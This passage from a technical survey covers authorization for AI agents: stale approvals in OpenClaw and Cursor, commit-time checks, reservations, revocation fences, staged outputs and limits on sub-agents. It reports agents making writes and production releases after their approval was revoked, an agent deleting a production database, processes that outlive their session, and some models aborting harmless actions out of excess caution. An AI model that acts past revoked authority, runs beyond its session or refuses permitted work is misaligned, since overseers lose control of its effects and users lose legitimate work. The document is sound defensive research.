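OpenClaw's gateway can queue actions for the other machines it controls and deliver them later. According to GitHub's *GHSA-WJ55-88GF-X564* (2026), the gateway did not check queued actions against the current command policy at delivery, so an action could still go out if the operator had removed its command from the permitted list after it was queued. Since version 2026.3.22, the gateway checks each queued action at delivery against the current permitted list and the current set of declared commands.

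GitHub rates the flaw as low severity. An attacker could only run an action that the policy had once allowed, which limits what they could gain. But an operator who tightens a policy would expect the change to apply to work that hasn't started. The fix leaves a smaller gap because, as Santos-Grueiro points out, the gateway checks the policy when it delivers the command, before the other machine executes it.

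In five of the advisories in Santos-Grueiro's collection, something changed after the approval. The oldest of the five concerns Cursor. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) describes how Cursor kept trusting a configuration file entry that a user had approved, even after someone edited it. The entry tells Cursor how to start an MCP server. In a shared code repository, any collaborator with write access could make that edit. Version 1.3 requires a new approval every time an entry changes, according to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025).

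The other three come from OpenClaw, and in each the approval recorded the text of a command but not what the text referred to.

- A command can name a script file. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) reports that someone could rewrite the script after the approval, and the new contents would run. OpenClaw now takes a snapshot of the script at approval and refuses to run a different one.
- A command can name a program without saying where it is, in which case the machine searches a list of folders. GitLab's *GHSA-q399-23r3-hfx4* (2026) describes how a change to that search could substitute another program. The fix ties the approval to the file that the name stood for, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25128* (2026).
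- A working directory can be a link that points to another folder. GitHub's *GHSA-MWCG-WFQ3-4GJC* (2026) says that OpenClaw compared the directory's name, so a link could point somewhere new by the time the command ran. OpenClaw now rejects linked directories for commands that need approval.

These repairs were hard to finish. The first fix for rewritten scripts, on March 7, covered shell scripts and a few other languages. The maintainers found two more script runners the next day and completed the fix on March 9. GitLab's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026) then reported the same gap for runners that OpenClaw didn't recognize, and version 2026.3.11 closed it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27545* (2026) records a variant of the directory problem in which the link was a parent folder.

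Checking a digest of the command would have caught none of the three, because the command's text stayed the same. Somebody has to give the harness a list of the outside facts that the approval depended on.

### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes a general rule in place of one patch per fact, and calls it commit-time authorization (CTA). At the commit point, the last moment at which the system can still withhold an effect, at least one complete and current justification must authorize that exact effect. A justification has five parts:

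| Part | What must hold at the commit point | Example: changing the status of ticket 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The approval is live and covers this exact effect | Approval 3 permits the change |
| Premises | The facts the approval depends on are still true | The ticket is still at version 7 |
| Dependencies | Everything that had to finish first has finished | The approval is final |
| Binding | The request is the one the approval describes | Same ticket, operation and content digest |
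| Eligibility | This line of work may still act | The example needs no such condition, but a task could require that nobody has cancelled its branch |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. It can leave out the other three where they don't matter.

Write *x* for the proposed effect together with the current state of the world, and *J* for a justification made up of a grant *g*, premises *P*, dependencies *O*, a binding *b* and an eligibility condition *e*. Slightly simplified, the rule is:

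Valid(*x*, *J*) = WellFormed(*J*) ∧ Live(*g*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*) ∧ Eligible(*e*)

CTA(*x*, *C*) = ∃ *J* ∈ *C* such that Valid(*x*, *J*)

The sign ∧ means "and", and ∃ means "there is at least one". *C* is the set of justifications that come with the pending action. In words, the system may carry out the action if at least one justification in the set passes every test. A justification is "well formed" if each required part appears exactly once, comes from a service that the policy trusts for that part, and names the justification it belongs to.

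Different systems usually own the parts of a justification. An approval service issues the grant, a ticket service keeps the version number, and the software that coordinates the agents records which branches are still active. Each system signs its own statement. The agent can pass along a justification's identifier but can't issue or alter the statements, so hostile text in its context can't produce a grant.

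The second line of the rule lets work continue when one approval lapses but another is still valid. If two managers have each approved a change and one withdraws, the other's approval is enough. A system that recorded only the first approval would refuse the change if the first manager withdrew, even though the second still authorizes it.

### Two halves of an approval

The order of the logic matters. CTA looks for a single justification that passes every test. It is easy to build a system that instead looks, for each test, for some justification that passes it. Santos-Grueiro shows the difference with the ticket:

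1. A manager gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which moves to version 8.
3. A manager gives approval 4 for version 8, then revokes it.
4. Nobody revokes approval 3.

| | Is the grant live? | Is the premise current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it names version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes, it names version 8 |

A check that takes each column separately finds a live grant in the first row and a current version in the second, so it lets the change through. Both statements are authentic, and nothing was stolen. But approval 3 was for an earlier version of the ticket, and the only approval of the current version is no longer live, so nobody currently authorizes the change.

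CTA rejects the mixture because its grant and premise refer to different justifications. In a test with LangChain, the service applied the change when Santos-Grueiro removed that comparison, but never received the request once the comparison was restored. A simpler fix is to include the ticket's version in the approval, so there is nothing to mix. This works when the approval service has the version, but not when the approval also depends on facts that only other services can confirm.

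None of the seventeen advisories involves this mistake, and Santos-Grueiro produced it only in constructed cases. It is therefore a risk when designing such checks, but not a known cause of incidents.

Premises also need the right scope, since a stale approval can pass if they cover too little and people have to approve actions again if they cover too much. In one set of tests, the policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so the service refused a write after a change to a field that didn't matter for the update. In another, counters covering an entire service blocked all nine harmless cases, while premises limited to the facts each action depended on allowed all nine.

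Three of the five stale approvals show the first risk. A policy under CTA must always check that the grant is live and that the request matches it. But a script's contents, a program's location and a link's target are premises, which CTA checks only if the policy's author thought to declare them. OpenClaw's maintainers would still have had to find the missing script runners themselves.

### Checking and writing in one step

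If the service checks the approval and then writes, the owner can revoke the approval in between. Adding another check just before the write shortens the interval but doesn't remove it. The check and the write have to be atomic, so no other change can come between them. A database can do this by locking the relevant records until both finish, or by making the write conditional on values it tests in the same operation.

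Santos-Grueiro compared the options on three small services that managed web-page accounts, tickets and branches of a team's work. Each defense faced 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized actions:

| Defense | Authorized actions completed | Unauthorized actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| Second check of the resource before writing | 12 | 9 |
| Full check, atomic with the write | 12 | 0 |
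| The same, after a first check by CommitGate | 12 | 0 |

The second check of the resource missed all three cases in which authority disappeared after the check. CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's own program for choosing a valid justification, made no difference to safety here because the service performed the full check itself. It does offer shared code for making that choice, early refusals and an explanation of what was missing.

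LangChain's approval component, for example, shows a person the state at the time the model requests a write, accepts the person's answer later, and then runs the tool without checking whether that state has changed. Across 23 paired runs with five models, unmodified LangChain applied 28 writes after the facts had changed. The system refused all 28 when an adapter checked before the tool ran and the ticket service checked again within its write. A more careful model would not have helped, because the model had no turn between the change and the write.

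An agent can invalidate its own approval. All five models grouped two updates to the same ticket into one message, and a person approved both at version 7. The first update moved the ticket to version 8. LangChain still applied the second update in all five runs, while the protected version refused it. Some users would find that refusal pedantic, because the person had seen both updates side by side. Approving both updates as one action would suit them better.

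### When another service holds the approval

A ticket service can lock its own records but not the approval service's, so if it checks that approval 3 is live, the approval may no longer be live by the time it writes. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived permission that the approval service issues for one action.

1. The approval service checks the full justification. It then issues a reservation that names the grant, the exact action, the resource's version, the policy's version, an expiry time and a number that it never reuses.
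2. The ticket service receives the request with the reservation.
3. In one atomic step, the ticket service confirms that the action and versions match, that the reservation hasn't expired and that nobody has used its number. It records the number and makes the change.

If a manager revokes an approval just after the approval service issues a reservation based on it, the action can still run until the reservation expires. The delay after revocation is at most τ + 2ε, where τ is the reservation's lifetime and ε is the most that either service's clock can differ from a common time. With a lifetime of one second and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the action can run up to 1.002 seconds after the approval is revoked. A scripted test confirmed this behavior using logical clock ticks. The approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 with expiry at 12, and the owner revoked the approval at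 11. The reservation still worked at 12 but not at 13.

Operators who can't accept any delay need reservations that the approval service can cancel, or a way for both services to commit together. For most others the exposure is small, because each reservation permits one action however fast the agent works. Under many time limits, a faster agent can take more actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory and state, describes a result by Parakhin that, for the same reason, limits the number of unauthorized operations instead of the time in which they can occur.

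Shortening a reservation's lifetime narrows the window, but legitimate actions may then not finish before the reservation expires. With sixteen workers writing to different targets from separate processes, about 96% of actions finished within a 100-millisecond reservation and nearly all within 300 milliseconds. When the sixteen shared one process, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, because their own software took a median of 342 milliseconds to use the reservation. When all sixteen tried to write to the same target, only one in each group could succeed, whatever the lifetime, because the first write changed the version that the other fifteen had named.

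Compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy and also used reservations, CommitGate added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check, and less than a millisecond to a complete operation that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Because the simpler program had checks too, these figures don't include the delay from having such checks at all. Putting the two services on separate cloud machines added another 2.4 to 3 milliseconds, and even the combined added delay is too short for a person waiting for an agent to notice.

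### What agents do when their authority changes

An agent that noticed every change in its authority or the relevant facts would rarely send a stale request. To measure how often agents notice, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks in which they had to read a record, prepare an update and write it. The system prompt allowed the update only while the approval and the conditions it depended on still held. Partway through, whoever controlled a relevant fact changed it, for example by withdrawing the approval or editing the record.

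Each task ran with two different changes, which makes 36 runs per model in each of three conditions. In the first, the agent got no signal. In the second, a factual notice arrived with the result of the preparation step. In the third, the agent had a tool for querying the current status. The service itself did not check authority in these runs. The table gives the runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorized change:

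| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's cyberattack filter, which also catches harmless security work, blocked some of the requests. It blocked every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the remaining runs are not a fair sample of the 36.

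The first column makes the models look more careless than they were. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent's tools could not have revealed the change in authority, so any agent that finished the task had to do so without authority. The other 14 runs are more informative because the agent could have discovered the change by rereading the record. GPT still acted without authority in 8 of them, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 that its provider answered.

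Notices worked well for the three strongest models. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model sent the write in the same message as the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped GPT, which queried it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet did so in only 12, and Fable in 13 of 27. Operators should therefore notify agents when authority changes instead of expecting them to ask. An owner can still revoke an approval after the agent last checks it, and only the service can catch that.

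In a separate experiment, the software told the model outright whether a record was still valid, and the model had to commit or abort without checking again. Qwen committed 207 of 215 invalid actions. GPT committed only 4, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones, on the grounds that they needed another check. Gemma and Sonnet committed none of the invalid actions but aborted more than half of the harmless ones. Some of this caution is reluctance to act at all, and a service that enforces the rule itself doesn't need that reluctance from the model.

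A task can continue after the service refuses a stale action. In 42 runs per model, the service checked authority and the agent still had a legitimate way to continue, such as rereading the record and preparing the change again. GPT found it in 30 runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. In all 13 of Fable's failures, the safety filter had refused a request.

In two longer tasks, agents did real programming work in OpenHands. Each agent fixed an old bug in Requests, a widely used Python library, ran the tests, and published the result to a production repository. Under the release instructions, the agent was to publish to a separately approved staging area if it lost the production approval. In one condition, the owner silently revoked the production approval after the agent had read it.

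GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did this four times. When the release service checked only that the repository was in the expected state, all 12 runs published to production without authority. All the published code passed its tests, so a benchmark that scored only the code would have recorded 12 successes. When the service also checked the approval as part of the publishing step, no run published to production. The agents switched to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. No agent checked the approval's status before first trying to publish.

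The instructions named the fallback, so this is weak evidence that agents would find one on their own. Qwen and Gemma published nothing in 30 of 32 runs, usually because they reached the run-length limit, so their results are little evidence about revocation. The service study is also small, with 18 synthetic tasks that each ran once per condition. Its percentages could change substantially with other tasks, but the main practical result doesn't depend on them because it follows from where the check is placed.

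### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro proved the central properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If every protected write passes through the service's check, and the check and the write are one atomic step, then every change in the service's log had a valid justification at the moment it happened. A reservation permits one use, for the action it names, within the time limit. Ruling out the mixture of approvals 3 and 4 also requires assuming that the services that issue statements correctly report which version each approval was for, and that no two justifications share an identifier.

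The proofs also assume that the policy lists every fact that matters. Proofs checked in Lean show that an atomic check with an incomplete policy can permit a forbidden change, and that the rule doesn't apply to any write that bypasses the service. The proofs cover a model of the system, not the Python programs that implement it, and leave out policy changes and crash recovery. The two prototypes that connect separate services don't meet the honesty condition as the proof states it, because neither takes the premise's version from the approval service's record in the required form.

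A competing paper by Shu reports that a reimplementation of CTA let through invalid changes in 44.5% of cases. Santos-Grueiro replies that Shu's version uses a different policy and a different final check. Both can be right, and their disagreement shows how much depends on what the proofs assume. Operators can adopt the rule without CommitGate. Cedar, an existing policy language, reproduced CommitGate's decisions in all 30 synthetic cases, but the surrounding software still has to look up the current facts and make the write atomic.

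### Jobs that outlive the session

Some queued work continues after the session that created it has ended. In Claude Code, a task that a user schedules within a session belongs to that session and expires after seven days. Anthropic says that resuming the session restores any task that hasn't expired, so someone who reopens Monday's session on Thursday may also restart Monday's tasks. It also says that these tasks follow the session's permission settings.

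Claude Code's cloud routines don't need a session or the user's computer. A routine can run shell commands on a schedule, and Anthropic says it runs without approval prompts. The user makes every decision at setup, by choosing the routine's instructions, repositories and connected accounts. This avoids the fatigue of repeated prompts, but months later the routine may still be acting on a choice the user would no longer make. Because nobody is there to ask, a change in circumstances can stop the routine only if the service it calls checks for that change.

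The right to create scheduled jobs therefore needs its own protection. OpenClaw reserves its scheduler for the owner, but GitLab's *GHSA-jr6x-2q95-fh2g* (2026) reports that callers with fewer rights could reach it by having an agent make the request. The output of scheduled jobs also needs careful handling. GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026) reports that output from some scheduled runs could enter the owner's main session labelled as trusted. The advisory rates this as low severity because it didn't bypass any permission check, though it could make hostile text more persuasive.

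Stopping an agent doesn't reliably stop what it has started. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks with small programs that needed no model. In every framework, at least one kind of tool could finish its work after the run had been reported as cancelled, usually because the tool ran on a separate thread that the framework couldn't interrupt. In three frameworks, an action also took effect after the caller had received a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only once the action was complete. OpenAI's kit avoided the problem by refusing to put a time limit on a tool that it couldn't interrupt.

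Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs that survive crashes. Unlike LangGraph (LangChain's workflow engine), Temporal did not rerun completed work after a restart. But a tool that didn't regularly report back to Temporal could still act after cancellation or a timeout, a limitation described in Temporal's documentation. The tests show that these failures can happen but don't measure how often. Khan also found 13 public reports of duplicated work or failed cancellation.

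Background processes on the user's machine raise the same difficulty. *AuthorityLens* (2026) found that a background process started by Codex could keep running after the command that launched it had ended, and that a new approval can give a new process wider access but doesn't change the access of one already running. Presumably a tighter policy doesn't affect a running process either, in which case the operator has to end it.

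Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of a successful shutdown don't prove that an agent's queued actions have stopped. An agent may have placed a message in another company's queue and reserved something there. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit. Even though all three steps succeed, a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation, because nothing in that path checks the token again.

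They propose retiring the authority itself in three steps. First, a central record marks the old authority as ended, so that no service can issue new permissions under it. Each service that can produce an effect then adds a fence, a lasting rule that refuses any action relying on the retired authority. Finally, the system accounts for every action that a service accepted before its fence was in place. A worker that also serves another user can continue only after the system switches it to that user's authority.

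In their tests, a program scheduled an action and the controller then tried to stop it. The late action still went through in both trials that used cancellation alone, and in the one trial that retired the authority without a fence. With the fence, the service refused the action in both trials, and again after a restart and when a second process was working from old data. The handful of trials all ran on one machine with simulated services, but each isolates a single cause.

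The scheme depends on services that support a fence and report what they accepted. Many outside services offer only a way to cancel. In that case, Zhu and Wang's system reports the shutdown as "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't change that result.

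## Holding effects back until a whole task can be released

Zhu and Wang's fences stop actions that an agent has already sent out, whereas staging keeps actions from going out. The agent works on drafts or copies, anything addressed to the outside world waits in an outbox, and a separate step releases or discards the result.

GitHub runs its automated repository agents this way. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent can read issues and code but can only add its own changes to a buffer. After the agent exits, fixed checks drop any operation that the workflow's author didn't permit, cap the rest (at three pull requests per run, for example), and remove secrets and unwanted links. GitHub publishes only what passes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some configurations publish content or merge pull requests automatically, so a person may never review the changes first. In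 that case, the most the agent can change depends on the fixed checks.

### Reviewing results instead of commands

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. User approval was part of the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command that didn't reveal what it would do to the files. Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved data that nobody could fully recover. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so the share is probably lower for misuse in general.

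The YoloFS filesystem holds every change in a staging area. The agent sees its changes as if they had been applied, but the actual files stay unchanged until the user commits the result, which the agent can't do. After each command, YoloFS also shows the agent which files changed and lets it return to an earlier snapshot.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage through in 10. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in 8. It accepted the changes in the other 3, in one case because it treated the deletion of the source folder as a normal part of deployment. Those changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but the test did not include users and so did not measure whether they would.

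On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS interrupted the user 0.4 times per task, while Claude Code alone did so 0.9 times. Their success rates were about the same. The interruption counts exclude the final review, which could be long after a big task. The format of that review also matters, and *StagedWorkspace* (2026), which stages office documents as well as code, shows changes cell by cell in a spreadsheet or slide by slide in a presentation.

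### When an effect becomes permanent

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) classifies defenses by when they decide whether an effect may become permanent. A later check can use more evidence but prevent less. The last column shows what follows from the order of the stages.

| Time of the decision | What the check can see | What it can no longer prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before planning | Prompts and other text | Nothing has happened yet, but the check has to predict what the agent will do |
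| When a tool is called | The tool, its arguments and its destination | Effects of earlier calls |
| During execution | Files, processes and network connections | Effects of earlier calls, and whatever this one has already done |
| Before release | The outgoing message or file | Local changes, and anything that left by another path |
| Afterwards | The full record | Any effect that has left the system |

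Cordon is a system that tries to let the check before release use evidence that normally exists only afterwards. It treats a task as a transaction, a database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, writes a note on the repair and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each call looks reasonable, but together the calls may publish the key.

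1. Cordon intercepts each tool call before it takes effect and assigns it to the task's transaction.
2. It gives every result an identifier and records which later results, changes and messages depend on it. The summary therefore remains linked to the logs even if it no longer contains the key word for word.
3. It writes the repair note to a shadow copy of the files. The agent can read the note there, but nobody outside the transaction can.
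4. It places the chat message in an outbox with its destination, its links to earlier results and the authority it needs.
5. When the task is ready, Cordon checks all of this together.
6. If the check passes, Cordon moves the local changes to the real files and releases the message. Otherwise it discards both, or holds the message for a person's approval.

Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a transaction *T* as:

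commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

The arrow means a commit may happen only if everything on the right is true. *C* stands for the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy. *E* is the set of outside effects, which must still be waiting. *W* and *D* are the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to reverse. After release, Cordon can guarantee much less. If it crashes after sending a message, it doesn't send the message again unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

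### Cordon's results

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, and an unprotected agent completed the harm in all of them. Imitations of existing defenses stopped 14 cases in time, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. In one case, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder, so a sandbox would not have blocked it, but Cordon did because the staged deletions exceeded a limit.

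The comparison's design favors Cordon. The researchers built both the workflows and the imitations, and Cordon's rules also define what counts as a violation. The 45 cases pair nine types of defense with five types of risk, so each defense faced only five cases and worked alone. The result of 45 out of 45 is good evidence that Cordon applies its rules across several steps, but weak evidence of how it would handle harms that its rules don't describe.

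Including approval time, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds when a person approved every risky action and 23.6 seconds when the person rejected them. Rejection saved time because it ended harmful tasks early, so it wouldn't speed up ordinary work. On subsets of two ordinary benchmarks, success rates were 90% and 100% with Cordon and 87.5% and 100% without it.

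Discarding a failed step took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. The usual restore commands in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, left stray files behind, and the agent couldn't continue in any trial. With an added cleanup command, it could continue in 12 of 15.

### Which effects can be reversed

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for truly restoring something. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Common effects meet these conditions to very different degrees:

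| Effect | What can reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| File edit | A copy saved beforehand | Damage to edits that others made later |
| Database write | Cancelling it before the commit, or restoring saved values afterwards | Whatever others did after reading the new values |
| Payment | Sometimes a refund | Fees, delay and a record of both payments |
| Sent message | Nothing, though a correction can follow | The recipient's knowledge of the message |
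| Disclosure of private data | Nothing, though replacing a leaked password makes it useless | The recipient's knowledge of the data |

A tool's name isn't enough to classify its effects. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that held unsaved text in a simple form, the text came back in the Chromium and Firefox versions they tested, but not in Safari. They also rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 that change anything, they provisionally rated 115 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's suggestions, 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and most of the others were more severe. Operators should therefore treat such ratings as judgments and check them against their own systems.

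Restoring the exact earlier state can destroy other people's work. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work. A merge that compared all three versions kept the colleague's paragraph, but when both had edited the same line, it left the decision to a person. In another case, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a test that compared only those two states would have passed.

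Undoing an action also takes preparation. Once an agent has deleted a database, nothing remains to rebuild it from, so *CoAgent* (2026) requires each tool, before it acts, to save whatever it would need to reverse the action. CoAgent treats outside mail and payments as unrecoverable and refuses those calls until agents earlier in the order have committed their work.

### Why compensation is not an undo

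When a system can't reverse an action, it can take a compensating action, such as a refund or a cancellation, but both actions will still have happened. *ACRFence* (2026) explains that returning an agent to a saved state doesn't undo its payments, and if the agent tries a payment again, the bank may treat it as a new one.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines compensation with staging. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. The hotel may still charge a cancellation fee, and its staff will have seen the booking.

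Atomix also makes a transaction wait for earlier work on the same resources. It first seals the transaction, so the agent can't add anything to it. Each transaction *T* has a position *e*(*T*) in a common order, and each resource *r* has a marker, called its frontier, that moves forward as earlier work finishes. A sealed transaction may commit only when:

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* read or may change

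In Atomix, if two agents change the same booking, the later one waits for the earlier one, while an agent working on another booking can continue. Atomix also cancels a waiting transaction if earlier work has changed something the transaction read.

To test the holding of emails, Mohammadi and colleagues made workflows fail in five ways, 100 times each, and counted the emails that went out when they shouldn't have:

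| Method | Invalid emails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Restoring a saved state and retrying | 200 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

All the methods delivered all 500 valid emails. The count for compensation is 400 because it came too late in four of the five kinds of failure, but this doesn't mean it fails 80% of the time in practice. Two other methods that held emails back also sent no invalid ones, but they needed more custom code for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on correct labels.

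### Reading cannot be rolled back

Staging writes doesn't protect data that the agent reads. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world, because rollback works differently for each. A harness can delete a context that contains a secret, but if the model runs on another company's servers, the secret has already reached them and may remain in logs. The owner can replace an exposed password but not an exposed medical record. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent reads sensitive locations, instead of waiting for the final review.

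Reading can also send data out, because an agent that fetches a web page sends the page's address, which may contain private information. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs against different approval rules. Of 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, a rule that required approval only before writes would have paused 18. A rule that also covered web requests made after the agent had read data would have paused all 29. In 1,209 harmless runs, the broader rule raised approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. The recordings all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

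### Delays, conflicts and services without drafts

An agent can't get a reply to an email that is still held in the outbox. If it needs a supplier's answer before it can place an order, the operator has to release the email early and split the task in two. A held email is also a queued action, so the release step has to check the email's authority again.

Other people and agents also keep working while a task's effects are held back. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives each coding agent its own copy of a project. Before a commit, it merges other agents' changes into that copy and can run a test there. If one agent has renamed a function that another still uses, the test can fail before anything reaches the real project. But *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes a merge after which the tests still passed, because the merge had replaced the setup that some of them were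 meant to use.

Mraz and colleagues also measured how coordination affects speed. On one coding task, running parts in parallel cut the time by about 40% but produced errors. With the missing dependencies added to the plan, the agents finished correctly and were still 1.23 times as fast as when they worked one after another.

Databases make staging easier because they already have transactions. The system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) runs an approved command inside a transaction, compares the actual changes with the approved ones and rolls them back if they don't match. Many outside services offer nothing similar. A harness can hold a request to such a service, but it can't release two irreversible requests as a unit. If the first of two emails goes out and the second fails, Atomix can only record what happened. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that only the services can remove this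 limit, and Mraz and colleagues want services to let agents stage, check and reverse changes.

Even a simple delay can help, provided it covers every route to the action. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted a customer's production database at Railway, a hosting company. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the API the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway recovered the data, and its API now has the same delay, which protects customers who notice the mistake in time.

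## Passing limited authority to sub-agents

Agents delegate for ordinary reasons, such as searching several folders at once or keeping long results out of the main context. But each new agent needs permissions, and if the harness takes them from a default setting instead of from the parent agent, an agent that can't delete a database may be able to start one that can. The usual rule is that a sub-agent may never hold more authority than its parent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that early proposals agree on narrowing authority at each step, but calls this a design intuition shared by a few sources, not a settled consensus.

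### What a sub-agent has to inherit

The rule covers more than the list of tools:

- Tool permissions: the sub-agent may use only operations and resources that its parent may use, and usually fewer. An agent that only has to summarize documents doesn't need its parent's permission to edit them.
- Sandbox: a parent confined to a sandbox can start only confined sub-agents.
- Network limits: an address that the parent can't contact stays closed to the sub-agent.
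- Remaining budget: the sub-agent gets a share of what the parent has left, not a fresh allowance.
- Prohibitions: whatever the operator has forbidden the parent to do, alone or in combination, the sub-agent may not do either.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds a time limit, under which a sub-agent's permission should end no later than its parent's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes what can happen otherwise, when an operator terminates a supervising agent and its sub-agents keep running unnoticed. In *L3M* (2026), a harness with formal proofs of its delegation checks, retiring an agent also retires every agent below it.

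The harness can enforce these limits at the moment of delegation. In an example from *DelegateGuard* (2026), an agent that summarizes confidential contracts is allowed to send results to the user or to internal systems. It can create a formatting agent that is allowed to send results only to the user. If it tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system refuses before the formatting agent's model proposes anything. *AGENTCAP* (2026) also checks, at the time of use, that each delegation in the chain has a valid signature, narrows the one before it and is still in force.

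A person can tell that permission to "read customer case 123" is narrower than permission to "read all support records", but software can't unless someone has defined how to compare permissions, as *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* points out.

Current products often copy the parent's authority without narrowing it. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex gives sub-agents the current sandbox policy and any approval choices the user has made during the session, even if a sub-agent's own settings file has different defaults. In Anthropic's kit, if the parent runs in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, so does every sub-agent. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns that developers can't override this for individual sub-agents. No sub-agent gets more authority than its parent this way, but one that only needs to read files may be able to change them. Developers can still forbid a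 tool, because Anthropic's deny rules apply in every mode. Some of Claude Code's built-in sub-agents also start with fewer tools. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes one for exploring code that can't use the editing tools.

### Combining two scopes

Muruaga's Agentic Principal Chain (APC), which blocked every data-theft attempt in its AgentDojo tests, narrows authority by a fixed rule at each hop, or handover from one agent to the next. The gateway applies the rule, so the agents have no say in the result. A scope *S* consists of the permitted resources *R*, action types *A* and data classes *D*, together with the forbidden combinations of actions *X*. Muruaga combines the parent's scope with the scope of the sub-agent's role as follows:

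*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The sign ∩ keeps only what appears in both sets, and ∪ keeps everything that appears in either. The sub-agent therefore receives only the permissions that its parent and its role both have, and must obey every prohibition that applies to either.

Suppose a main agent is tidying a project folder. It starts a cleanup agent, which starts a helper:

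| | Resources | Actions | Data classes | Forbidden pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent has | Reports, drafts, mailbox | Read, write, delete, email | Public, internal, confidential | Read + email |
| Cleanup role allows | Reports, drafts, web pages | Read, write, delete | Public, internal | Write + delete |
| Cleanup agent gets | Reports, drafts | Read, write, delete | Public, internal | Read + email, write + delete |
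| Helper role allows | Drafts, mailbox | Write, delete, email | Public, internal, confidential | None |
| Helper gets | Drafts | Write, delete | Public, internal | Read + email, write + delete |

The main agent has mailbox access and the helper's role allows it, but the cleanup agent doesn't have it and so can't pass it to the helper. The helper may write or delete drafts, but the forbidden pair added at the first hop stops it from doing both in one session. The gateway also checks forbidden pairs against the actions of earlier agents in the chain, so an agent can't do the first action in a pair and delegate the second.

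### Why the blast radius can't grow

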